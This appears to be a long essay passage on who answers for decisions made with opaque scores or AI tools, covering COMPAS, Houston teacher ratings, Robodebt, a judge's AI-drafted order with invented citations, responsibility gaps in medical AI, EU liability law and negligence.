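Researchers could also look for the score's influence across many cases. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and scores of 8 and above count as high risk. Defendants who score 7 and 8 should be very similar, so if judges imprisoned 40% of those who scored 7 and 60% of those who scored 8, the label "high" would probably be affecting sentences, whatever reasons the judges had written. The state could learn from such a study that its rule wasn't working, but not which defendants with a score of 8 would otherwise have got probation.

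Wisconsin justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS well enough, even after repeatedly questioning the lawyers. She wanted judges who use such a tool to discuss its strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would show whether they knew what the score measured. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the majority also warned of possible future due process violations if judges don't fully understand the tool's limits.

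### Scores that the employer could not check

Houston's school district evaluated teachers with a secret formula, owned by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Education Week (2017) reports that the formula counted for a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011 to 2016, and that the district could dismiss teachers because of it. Court records cited by Courthouse News Service show that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

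Nine teachers and their union sued over the teachers' performance scores. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas accepted that wanting to measure how well employees perform is not inherently wrong. Judge Stephen Smith found that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, so he rejected the claim that the scores were too irrational to use. But he let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal was entitled to enough detail to show any mistake in the decision, and without the formula and the data she could not tell whether her score was right.

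The district couldn't tell either. It had told teachers it would not correct an individual teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores. Smith was alarmed that an error about one teacher could affect every other teacher in the district. A head teacher who had to defend a dismissal could say that SAS had produced the score, but not that anyone in Houston had confirmed it.

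SAS had a legitimate interest in protecting its product, and Smith did not order it to publish the formula. He wrote that if a public agency's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the algorithm secret. This rightly puts the burden on the government to find a method it can defend for deciding whom to dismiss.

The case settled in October 2017, so no court made a final ruling on whether Houston had violated the teachers' rights. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on these scores, since the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the standards the court set out.

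Loomis and the Houston teachers were both scored by secret formulas, but the courts treated them differently, partly because the scores played different roles in the decisions. Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into his score, and his judge gave other grounds for the sentence. A Houston teacher's score was a large part of the case against her. It still seems strange that a teacher could demand more information about a formula that threatened her job than a defendant could about one his judge mentioned when sending him to prison.

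### Debts without a ground

Officials can be unable to justify a computer's output because the method is secret or complex, but also because its reasoning is unsound. Robodebt, the Australian income-averaging scheme in Vredenburgh's example, used simple arithmetic and no AI. People's entitlement depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. An official required to write out the reason for one of the scheme's debts would have had to write something like "She earned $1,000 in this fortnight because that is a twenty-sixth of her income for the year," and any reader could see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

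Nobody had to write reasons for these debts. The computer compared tax records with benefit records, and the government sent letters asking people to confirm or correct any difference. Those who couldn't find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier, could receive a debt based on their average income. The government left people to prove that they didn't owe the money it demanded.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging alone would not be a lawful basis for a debt. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, repeatedly reached the same conclusion. His decisions were not published, and the department did not appeal against them. It continued to use averaging on other people, although Carney's reason applied to every debt calculated this way.

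When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, so the court never had to rule on whether averaging was lawful. The government conceded that it was not that November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

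Robodebt suggests that simple, readable systems do not solve the problem of answerability. Officials could have understood the calculation in five minutes, and some did. But they lacked a justification, and the scheme allowed them to collect money without stating one.

### An order with invented facts

A different danger is that language models can invent the contents of a written decision. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named people who were not parties to the case, cited statements from witnesses who did not exist, and quoted words that were not in the law. He replaced the order three days later, after the state's lawyers asked about the errors. In August he treated the mistakes as clerical and declined to say more (ABA Journal, *'No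 further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*).

That October, after questions from Senator Charles Grassley, Wingate (2025) wrote to the federal courts' administrators that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. He said the court had issued an early draft by mistake before the usual checks, and that he had removed that draft from public view so nobody would cite it. He had used "clerical" to mean that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. In future, a second clerk would review every draft, and staff would attach printed copies of all the cases cited.

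This explains how the errors got into the order, but not why the order was still right without them. In *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, the reporter Spencer Brewer (2026) writes that one judge at the appeal hearing asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Removing the invented facts should have weakened Wingate's case for blocking the law, unless they had not mattered to him, in which case it is hard to see why they were there. Some of them were false quotations from the law itself, whose wording is central to whether it is too vague.

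In Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch (2026), decided on 22 October, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals set aside Wingate's later and longer-lasting injunction and gave the case to another judge. *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes the court's reasons for reassigning the case. Wingate had "merely excised" the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, which suggested that he would find it hard to abandon his first view. The court thought he might understandably be tempted to prove he had been right all along.

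The ruling does not establish that a judge will lose a case whenever a clerk's AI tool invents something. The court also thought Wingate had got the law wrong and barely looked at the state's arguments, and it might have set aside the injunction for those reasons alone. One of the three judges, Haynes, joined only the paragraph that set the injunction aside and reassigned the case, according to *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), on the conservative website Hot Air.

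Two months earlier, the same court had reviewed a judge's decision to overrule a lender's objection in SEC v. Hill. According to 600 Camp, a blog about the Fifth Circuit, the judge had adopted a court-appointed receiver's analysis in one paragraph. The appeal court held that this violated due process because the judge had not independently traced the facts and the law. The same principle would apply to a judge who adopted a chatbot's analysis in the same way, however good the analysis was.

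Until recently, detailed written reasons were fairly good evidence that someone had worked through a case, because writing them took work. A language model can now produce detailed reasons for either outcome in seconds. Such reasons still commit the judge to a general ground for the decision, and an appeal court can still review them, but they are now weak evidence that the judge considered the case.

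### Checking a citation and checking a score

An invented citation is easy to expose. Wingate's replacement order still relied on a case called Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk and gave a volume and page for it, but anyone with access to a law library can open the volume and find that the case isn't there. Invented witnesses and quotations are nearly as easy to catch, because both sides can check the court file and the text of the law. It takes longer to discover that a real case doesn't support the point a judge cites it for, but a lawyer can do so by reading the case.

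A faulty citation may go uncorrected even after someone has checked it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, pointed out within days that the Cousins case did not seem to exist. But Wingate made the order part of his later injunction, and the citation was still there when the appeal court heard the case more than a year afterwards.

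A defendant with a risk score is in a worse position. He can check whether the program had the right age and number of arrests, but not whether it weighted them sensibly. Validation can't show whether he is an exception. If the judge sends him to prison, the prediction can't be tested either, because nobody will find out what he would have done if released.

Chatbot drafts and opaque risk scores therefore need different remedies. A judge whose clerk uses a chatbot can require the clerk to attach every source and can read them before signing. Checking the sources behind a risk score would leave the most important step, from the data to the score, unchecked. The judge therefore has to ask for evidence that the score is accurate, as judges do with expert evidence, and needs a ground for the sentence that the defendant can dispute. The two problems can also occur together. An official who stops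 a benefit because of an opaque score could ask a chatbot to write the letter, and every fact in it could be correct even though none was the reason for the decision.

### Suing the judge

T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer going through a divorce in Nevada, believed a judge had let AI decide part of his case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Judge Mari Parlade had rejected five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required phrase, "memorandum of points and authorities". Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters, and that only a machine would have missed it. A person in a hurry could have missed it too. Berman (2026) notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that nothing in the federal court's decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

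Phillips sued Judge Parlade in federal court. American judges are immune from such suits even when they act maliciously, unless they clearly have no jurisdiction or the act is not judicial. Phillips argued that a judge who leaves the whole decision to AI has not performed a judicial act. The court disagreed and dismissed the case in August (Phillips v. Parlade, 2026). Ruling on motions is a normal part of a judge's work, and Phillips cited no authority for the idea that using AI takes away a judge's jurisdiction.

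The court did not decide whether judges may delegate their decisions to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports law professor Eugene Volokh's view that litigants can still appeal, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint. Immunity exists so that judges can decide cases without worrying about being sued, and it can serve that purpose even if they must answer for their decisions in other ways.

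An appeal would suit Phillips's complaint better than a lawsuit. Parlade gave a reason for rejecting his motions, and a higher court can check whether the motions contain the phrase without finding out who or what overlooked it. An appeal is much less useful when the stated reasons are adequate but were not the judge's own, because the file may not show this. A disciplinary body can at least ask the judge what happened. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a state judge in Oklahoma admitted to an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases.

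### What judges may use AI for

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI to federal judges and their staff in July 2025. The Office warned them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and advised them to verify whatever it produces. It also reminded them that they are accountable for work done with AI, asked them to consider whether to disclose its use, and encouraged each court to develop its own policy. The guidance leaves much to individual judges, who may not notice if a clerk ignores it.

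In England and Wales, the senior judiciary published guidance on AI in December 2023 and revised it twice in 2025. Judges are personally responsible for whatever appears in their name. They can use AI to summarise long documents or draft emails, but the guidance recommends against using it for legal analysis, or for research that they cannot verify independently. If they follow the guidance, they don't generally have to disclose that they used AI, just as they don't have to describe their other preparation for a judgment.

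Christopher McNall, a judge in the tribunal that hears tax appeals, chose to state in his decision in VP Evans v HMRC (2025) that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers. The dispute was about whether the tax authority had to disclose certain documents. He had checked the summaries, treated them only as a first draft and done no legal research with AI. He thought the case was suitable for AI use because he was deciding it from written arguments, without a hearing, and did not have to judge whether anyone was telling the truth. He wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely by himself.

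Readers have to take McNall's word for that last point, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court took the sentencing judge's word in Loomis. But his disclosure gives the parties something they can check. A summary is most likely to do harm by leaving something out, and each side knows what it argued. If the decision overlooks one of the losing side's points, that side can now guess that the summary left it out, and can raise this on appeal.

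Judges who are open about using AI may suffer for it. In a February 2026 Fifth Circuit opinion, Judge Edith Jones noted that a trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* how AI helped him with an election case. She acknowledged that this might not be the case under appeal, but warned that AI must not replace legal judgment (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). LegalTech Monitor's *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI* (2026) replied that the interview showed the judge using AI wisely and responsibly. Other judges could easily conclude that silence is safer. A rule requiring every judge to disclose any use of AI that materially affected a decision would remove the advantage of silence and give appeal courts a reason to look more closely at those decisions.

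## Dividing responsibility among professional, institution and developer

Judge McNall could tell the parties to a tax dispute how he had used Copilot, but probably not what data Microsoft had trained it on. Most professionals who use AI are in a similar position. The doctor in the skin clinic did not design the tool that flags moles, and she may have had no say in buying it. To account for relying on it, she needs other people to answer the questions about the tool that she can't.

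### Who can answer which question

| Question about the mole tool | Who should be able to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did it learn from, and which patients did the studies leave out? | The developer |
| Which errors did training penalise most? | The developer |
| Why did the clinic buy this tool, and how well does it work on the clinic's own patients? | The institution |
| Has anyone checked it since the last update? | The institution |
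| Does its record apply to this patient, and why operate instead of waiting? | The doctor |

This division gives each question to whoever can best answer it. Suppose an update makes the tool miss 30% of cancers instead of 10%. A doctor who checks 500 moles a year, 2% of them cancerous, should expect it to miss three cancers a year instead of one. She may never hear about them, because nobody sends a cleared mole to the laboratory and the patient may go elsewhere when it grows. A group of clinics that checks 20,000 moles a year should expect 120 missed cancers instead of 40, and could find many of them by searching later hospital records.

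The developer has to supply the facts about design and training data, and RICS already tells surveying firms to record any gaps in what a supplier discloses. But neither the developer nor the hospital's purchasing committee has met the patient, so only the doctor can find out details such as that his last wound took months to heal.

### "My hospital checked it"

The doctor needs to know enough of the other parties' answers to justify using the tool. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call this information an institutional explanation. It covers what the designers wanted the system to do, how clinicians helped shape it, how it performed in real clinics, which patients it suits and when its next audit is due. They think a professional needs this explanation before an accuracy score or a heat map can mean much to her.

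They support this with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. A post-hoc explanation would have told doctors that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which they found absurd. It would probably not have mentioned the aggressive care that explained the lower risk, because that care consisted of many small differences in treatment. Someone who knew the system had to point it out.

An institutional explanation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used an Epic algorithm to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives, which were hearsay and studies that had not been peer reviewed. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and doctors knew much more. Hospitals could no longer justify using the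 algorithm without testing it.

Suppose the skin clinic's patient asks why he should trust the tool, and the doctor says, "My hospital checked it." That answers his question if she can thim what the hospital checked, on which patients, when and with what result. Otherwise she is only referring him to someone else, which may be good enough if that person exists and can answer him before he has to decide. Patients already rely on hospitals for a lot, and few ask to see a surgeon's licence, because they trust the system of training and certification behind it.

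Theunissen and Browning describe the case of a friend of one of them, whose cancer was gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. An AI system predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return. The staff pressed her to have the treatment, but they could not tell her how the system was trained, which cancers it was best at or when it had last been evaluated. This is one patient's story, told second-hand, but answering those questions does not require seeing inside the system.

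Their proposal has a weakness, because much of the explanation would come from the designers, who want to sell the product. The designers' account of how carefully they consulted doctors is much less useful than the clinic's own count of missed cancers.

### The responsibility gap

Even if everybody can answer their own questions, it may be unclear who is responsible for a particular mistake. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in an operating manual what the machine will do, and so passes control of it to the user. Someone who burns his house down with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

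A machine that learns does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is safe to cross and then falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have predicted what it would learn on Mars. He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to take responsibility, which he calls the responsibility gap.

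One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its developers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss cancer. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits beforehand. Requiring an expert to confirm each result wouldn't help either, because the system is meant for places that don't have one.

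But this example also suggests that the gap is smaller than Matthias thinks. The published error rates give a doctor some of the information that a manual would. If she knows that one flag in three is false, she can't predict which one, but she can decide whether to accept that risk and explain her decision. He says that holding someone responsible can mean either expecting her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or resenting or praising her. In the cancer case there may be nobody to resent, but several people can explain what they did. The mole tool also stays the same between updates, so the clinic has more control over it than anyone had over the Mars vehicle.

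*AI and Moral Responsibility* uses the history of lifts to object to the idea of a responsibility gap. Lifts had human operators about a century ago, and nobody seems to have complained of such a gap when automation replaced them. Liability moved to the manufacturer for bad design, the building's owner for poor maintenance or the passenger for misuse. This precedent is encouraging, but an engineer can usually inspect a broken lift and tell bad design from poor maintenance. It may be much harder to tell whether an opaque AI tool missed a melanoma because of its training data, the clinic's new camera or bad luck.

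### Sharing responsibility on purpose

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, accept that responsibility gaps exist and want people to fill them voluntarily. In their main example, a radiologist thinks a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

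Some philosophers would say that nobody did wrong, because the radiologist followed a sound standard of care. Others would hold him responsible because he chose to delegate. Ezio Di Nucci, for instance, argues that if a hospital lets software draw lots for scarce treatment, it is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts. Lang and colleagues reply that meeting the standard of care doesn't settle the moral question, and that it is strange to give the radiologist all the blame for a conclusion he reached jointly with a machine.

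They divide what remains into four gaps:

- the anticipatory gap, about foreseeing where the tool will go wrong and preventing harm;
- the explanatory gap, about telling patients how the tool reached its conclusion;
- the retrospective accountability gap, about making up for harm already done;
- the corrective gap, about stopping the same error from happening again.

Developers would take on the anticipatory and corrective gaps, and hospitals and their staff would take on the other two. The radiologist would apologise, the hospital would help with the family's costs even if it did not consider the error malpractice, and the developer would use the case to improve the tool. Lang and colleagues argue that all of them chose to build or use a system knowing that they could not foresee its errors, so refusing to take responsibility would be wrong, though not blameworthy. They borrow the term "forced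 supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen for a choice between doing more than duty requires and doing something wrong without being blameworthy.

This proposal is humane, and in one respect it isn't new. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of responsibility gaps shows what health professionals' obligations were before AI. A decent doctor whose patient reacts badly to a properly tested drug already apologises and helps, without claiming to have been careless.

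But even if the radiologist takes responsibility for the explanatory gap, he still can't say why the tool called the tumour benign. He can explain why he deferred to it, but the apology that Lang and colleagues write for him does so only in part. In it, he says that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes and believed he was sparing the patient an invasive procedure. He leaves out what the patient would most want to know, which is that he had suspected cancer himself.

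The proposal also depends on goodwill. If a developer refuses to take part, the patient can say that the developer acted wrongly but, on this account, can't blame it. Lang and colleagues respond to the worry that an apology could invite a lawsuit by arguing that a more accurate tool should mean fewer errors to sue over. That may be true across the profession, but it won't reassure the doctor who has to apologize.

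### The nearest person takes the blame

Without an agreed division of responsibility, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. When the plane's angle was steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The two pilots also pushed their sticks in opposite directions, and the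 controls didn't show either of them what the other was doing.

French investigators listed several causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that the autopilot did most of the flying on such planes, so pilots had less practice for an emergency like this one. Airbus had also begun replacing sensors of this type before the crash, but had not yet replaced those on this plane.

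In May 2026, nearly 17 years after the crash, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court found that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and not properly informed airlines, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for it. The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. The ruling is not final, as dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

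Elish does not think this always happens. After the Therac-25 radiotherapy overdoses, the press blamed the machine, partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. She is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

British doctors have some reason to worry about being blamed for the failures of AI systems. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, warns that if an AI-written discharge summary leaves out something important, the clinician whose name is on it will be held accountable. Nazem writes for an organisation that defends doctors, so this is not a neutral view. According to a summary of a report by HSJ (2026), a health service journal, the GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, each against a different doctor, and six more in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show that the complaints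 were aimed at the wrong people. The GMC regulates individuals, so a complaint about a hospital's purchasing has to go elsewhere, and many patients know their doctor's name but not who bought the software.

### What European law assigns

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility in much the same way as the table above. It calls the developer of a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data and write instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

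- use the system according to those instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data suit the system's purpose, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, and if it may be dangerous, stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

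A hospital that makes a doctor responsible for overseeing an AI system must also support her in doing so. If it gives her no time for oversight, it has created a "moral crumple zone", in which she takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

These duties do not apply yet, because the July 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in medical devices, including the mole tool, from 2 August 2028.

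The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely, although the developer may rebut this. Developers are also liable for defects caused by their updates, or by their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

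This helps patients harmed by opaque tools, who could seldom prove what went wrong inside them. But a tool is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A tool that misses one cancer in ten, as its developer said it would, is probably not defective just because it missed a particular patient's. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not help a claimant whose benefit an office wrongly stopped. It covers products but not services, so a patient who thinks the clinic should have tested the tool, or that the doctor misused it, has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

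Stricter liability for developers could also make more work for doctors. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expected manufacturers of systems that search patients' records to protect themselves by flagging anything that might be relevant, which physicians would then have to read. The mole tool's developer could do the same by lowering the tool's cut-off. The tool would then miss fewer cancers but give the doctor many more false alarms to sort through.

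### When each party points to another

Suppose the tool classifies a mole on a man with very dark skin as benign, and the mole turns out to be melanoma. He asks why anyone trusted the tool for him. The developer says it included a warning in the instructions about limited testing on skin like his. The clinic says that regulators had approved the tool and that it expected doctors to use their judgment. The doctor says the clinic gave her the tool and never mentioned a warning.

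All three statements may be true. The developer knew about the limit and the doctor knew about the patient, but nobody put the two facts together. A division of responsibility therefore has to cover how information passes between the parties as well as the tasks each one performs. Someone at the clinic should be responsible for reading the developer's warnings, passing them on to doctors, and reporting doctors' doubts back to the developer.

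The patient also needs one place to take his question. The clinic is the best candidate, because it chose the tool, sets the doctor's working conditions and can require information from the developer by contract. If the developer won't agree to provide it, the clinic shouldn't buy the tool. Houston's school district had no such power over the company that scored its teachers, and could not tell a teacher whether her score was right. The doctor should still explain her own part without waiting for the others.

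An AI tool can miss a man's cancer even when the developer disclosed its error rate, the clinic tested it on patients like him, and the doctor used it properly. Matthias notes that when an accident is no one's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. A compensation fund could do this for patients, without requiring them to prove a defect or show that someone was at fault. It could pay for the man's treatment, but the clinic would still owe him an explanation of why it relied on the tool.

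## Judging blame for errors the professional could not detect

Of 1,000 patients at the skin clinic, 20 have cancer. The tool clears 884 patients, including two with melanoma, so a cleared mole has a 1 in 442 chance of being cancerous. Suppose the doctor sends home a man whose melanoma the tool missed, and a year later another doctor finds that the cancer has spread.

The patient is entitled to ask the first doctor why she sent him home, but it is less clear that he can fairly blame her. She didn't know the tool was wrong about him, and his result looked exactly like the other 883.

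### When ignorance is an excuse

A nurse who injects a drug from a bottle that the factory mislabelled may kill a patient, but nobody would blame her if she had no way of knowing the label was wrong. Under what philosophers call the knowledge condition on blame, a person is to blame for a harm only if she knew she was wrongly risking it or is at fault for not knowing. They argue mostly about when someone is at fault for not knowing.

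In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith, a different philosopher from the Smith who wrote about answerability, gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving the baby too much oxygen. He didn't know about the danger, but he would have known if he had read a recent article in his medical journal. Smith separates the "benighting" act of not reading the journal, which leaves him ignorant of the danger, from the wrong he then does unwittingly by giving the oxygen. Whether he is to blame for the second depends on whether he is to blame for the first, and on whether he knew that neglecting his reading risked this kind of mistake.

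Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen drew a more radical conclusion from this way of tracing blame. They argue that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance, and so for some earlier act that led to it. If she did that act out of ignorance too, the same test applies to it, so she is to blame only if the chain leads back to something she did knowing it was wrong. Suppose the doctor missed a training session on the tool's limits because she sincerely thought her patients needed her more that afternoon. Unless she knowingly did wrong earlier in the chain, she isn't to blame for missing the session or for any mistake that resulted. Rosen added that we seldom know whether people thought they were doing wrong at the time, so we should seldom be confident in blaming anybody.

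Other philosophers reply that failing to know what one should know is enough for blame. George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets drawn into a long argument and forgets about the dog. She never decides to do something she thinks is wrong, yet most people would blame her. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is blameworthy if the person could reasonably have been expected to correct it and failed to do so because of a fault such as laziness or overconfidence.

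The reply is more convincing than the regress, at least for professionals. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, a doctor who felt guilty about missing the training could be to blame for the results, but a doctor too complacent to think about it could not. That seems backwards. A doctor has also accepted a job that requires her to know certain things, and her patients rely on her to know them. But Rosen is right to ask whether she had a fair chance to do better. If the clinic never passed on a warning from the tool's developer, she can hardly be at fault for not knowing its contents.

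### Where an earlier failure could lie

The doctor may have made a mistake before the man arrived. If she chose the tool after reading only the manufacturer's brochure, she should have known she had no good evidence that it worked. If a hospital committee chose it and told her how well it had performed on local patients, the committee is mostly to blame if the choice was poor.

She may also have ignored a limit she knew about. Suppose the instructions warn that the tool is unreliable for moles on the soles of the feet. If she had read the warning and the man's melanoma was on his sole, she has no excuse. If it was on his back and she had not read the instructions, he could criticise her for carelessness, but that carelessness did not contribute to what happened to him.

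A skipped check is harder to assess. Suppose, as before, that the doctor on her own catches 80% of melanomas, including 80% of those the tool misses. If she let the man go without examining his mole, she gave up an 80% chance of noticing something. But a mole that she finds suspicious and the tool clears has only a 0.9% chance of being cancerous, far below the clinic's 10% threshold for surgery. Even a careful doctor would probably not have operated, though she might have asked him to come back in three months for another photograph. He therefore probably missed only that follow-up because of the skipped check.

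If she did examine the mole but saw the tool's result first, automation bias may have kept her from noticing anything, as it seems to have done with the British mammogram readers. It would be harsh to blame her for an error that most competent colleagues would also make. It is fairer to ask whether she or the clinic knew about the bias and could have arranged for her to examine the mole before seeing the result.

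She may also have lost the skill she needed. Sparrow and Hatherley write that individual doctors can get out of practice, medical schools can stop teaching a skill, and eventually a whole profession can forget it. There is some evidence of the first. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. Endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before and 22.4% after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

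When a doctor loses skill by relying on a tool, it is hard to trace blame to an earlier act. She did nothing wrong on any particular day by accepting the tool's help, and she may not have noticed that she was getting worse. But if she can be blamed for not knowing things she should have known, she can be at fault for never testing herself. A clinic could make this easy by having her assess 50 old photographs a year without the tool and comparing her answers with the laboratory's. If she was never taught to recognise a melanoma, the fault lies with whoever trained her and put her in charge of the clinic.

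### Judging the decision to rely

Suppose she did none of these things. The tool had a good local record, she knew its limits, and she looked at the mole first and thought it harmless. Matthias would say that there can be a responsibility gap here because nobody could have foreseen the error. Sparrow and Hatherley think this is a mistake, because uncertainty is normal in medicine and doesn't stop us judging doctors. When a drug fails to work on a cancer, we don't expect the doctor to have known that it would fail. We ask whether the doctor was justified in prescribing it, given what they could know about its chances of working. Likewise, we can ask whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the tool, even though we don't expect her to have predicted its output.

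Sparrow and Hatherley think a responsibility gap would open only if the machine were itself something like a moral agent, and no current or foreseeable system is. They therefore divide responsibility among the designer, the institution and the doctor, as they would for any other complex technology. If all three met their obligations, Sparrow and Hatherley are willing to conclude that nobody did wrong, as when a patient has an allergic reaction that no one could reasonably have anticipated.

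This is a good account of the man's case. Suppose a second doctor sends home a patient with melanoma after her tool clears his mole, but she knows nothing about the tool's accuracy. Neither doctor could have foreseen the error, yet the first doctor's decision was reasonable and the second's was reckless. The second doctor would have been just as reckless if the mole had been harmless. We can see this difference without knowing why either tool cleared a mole, which supports the reliability view, at least for blame.

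Whether the first doctor acted reasonably depends on what else she could have done, as well as on the error rate. Photographing every cleared mole again in three months would take 884 appointments to catch two cancers, and the clinic may be right not to offer that. But she could have told every patient to come back if the mole grew, bled or changed colour. That takes ten seconds, and she didn't need to understand AI to know that one cleared mole in 442 is cancerous. If she told the man only that the computer had found nothing, he has a fair complaint.

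The comparison with drugs is also weaker after the first mistake. Sparrow and Hatherley themselves warn that an incompetent doctor might harm dozens of patients, while a faulty AI system could harm hundreds of thousands. Once the clinic learns that the tool missed this man's melanoma, the next doctor has to consider that error when deciding whether to rely on the tool.

### What a court would ask

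To win a negligence claim, the man generally has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this caused him harm. Courts judge her by what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, so trying her best is no defence. In Nettleship v Weston (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, even though she could not yet meet it. Courts therefore don't look for a knowing wrong, whereas Zimmerman and Rosen do. For the same reason, losing a negligence case doesn't prove that a doctor deserves moral blame.

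The best-known analysis of how this applies to AI is by Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They developed it further in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024), which is mainly about American law. In their example, a doctor treating a patient with migraines can prescribe an established drug, which is standard care, or a newer one that doctors don't normally use for migraines because its side effects can be severe. An AI system recommends one of them.

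| The AI recommends | That advice is | The doctor | The patient | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
| Standard drug | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Standard drug | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | No |
| Standard drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |
| Unusual drug | Right | Follows it | Recovers | No |
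| Unusual drug | Right | Rejects it | Suffers harm | No |
| Unusual drug | Wrong | Follows it | Suffers harm | Yes |
| Unusual drug | Wrong | Rejects it | Recovers | No |

The AI's advice does not change the liability outcomes in the last column. The doctor is likely to be liable only if she departed from standard care and the patient came to harm. Price and colleagues conclude that she has a legal incentive to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes much of the AI's value if it can find better treatments than the standard one.

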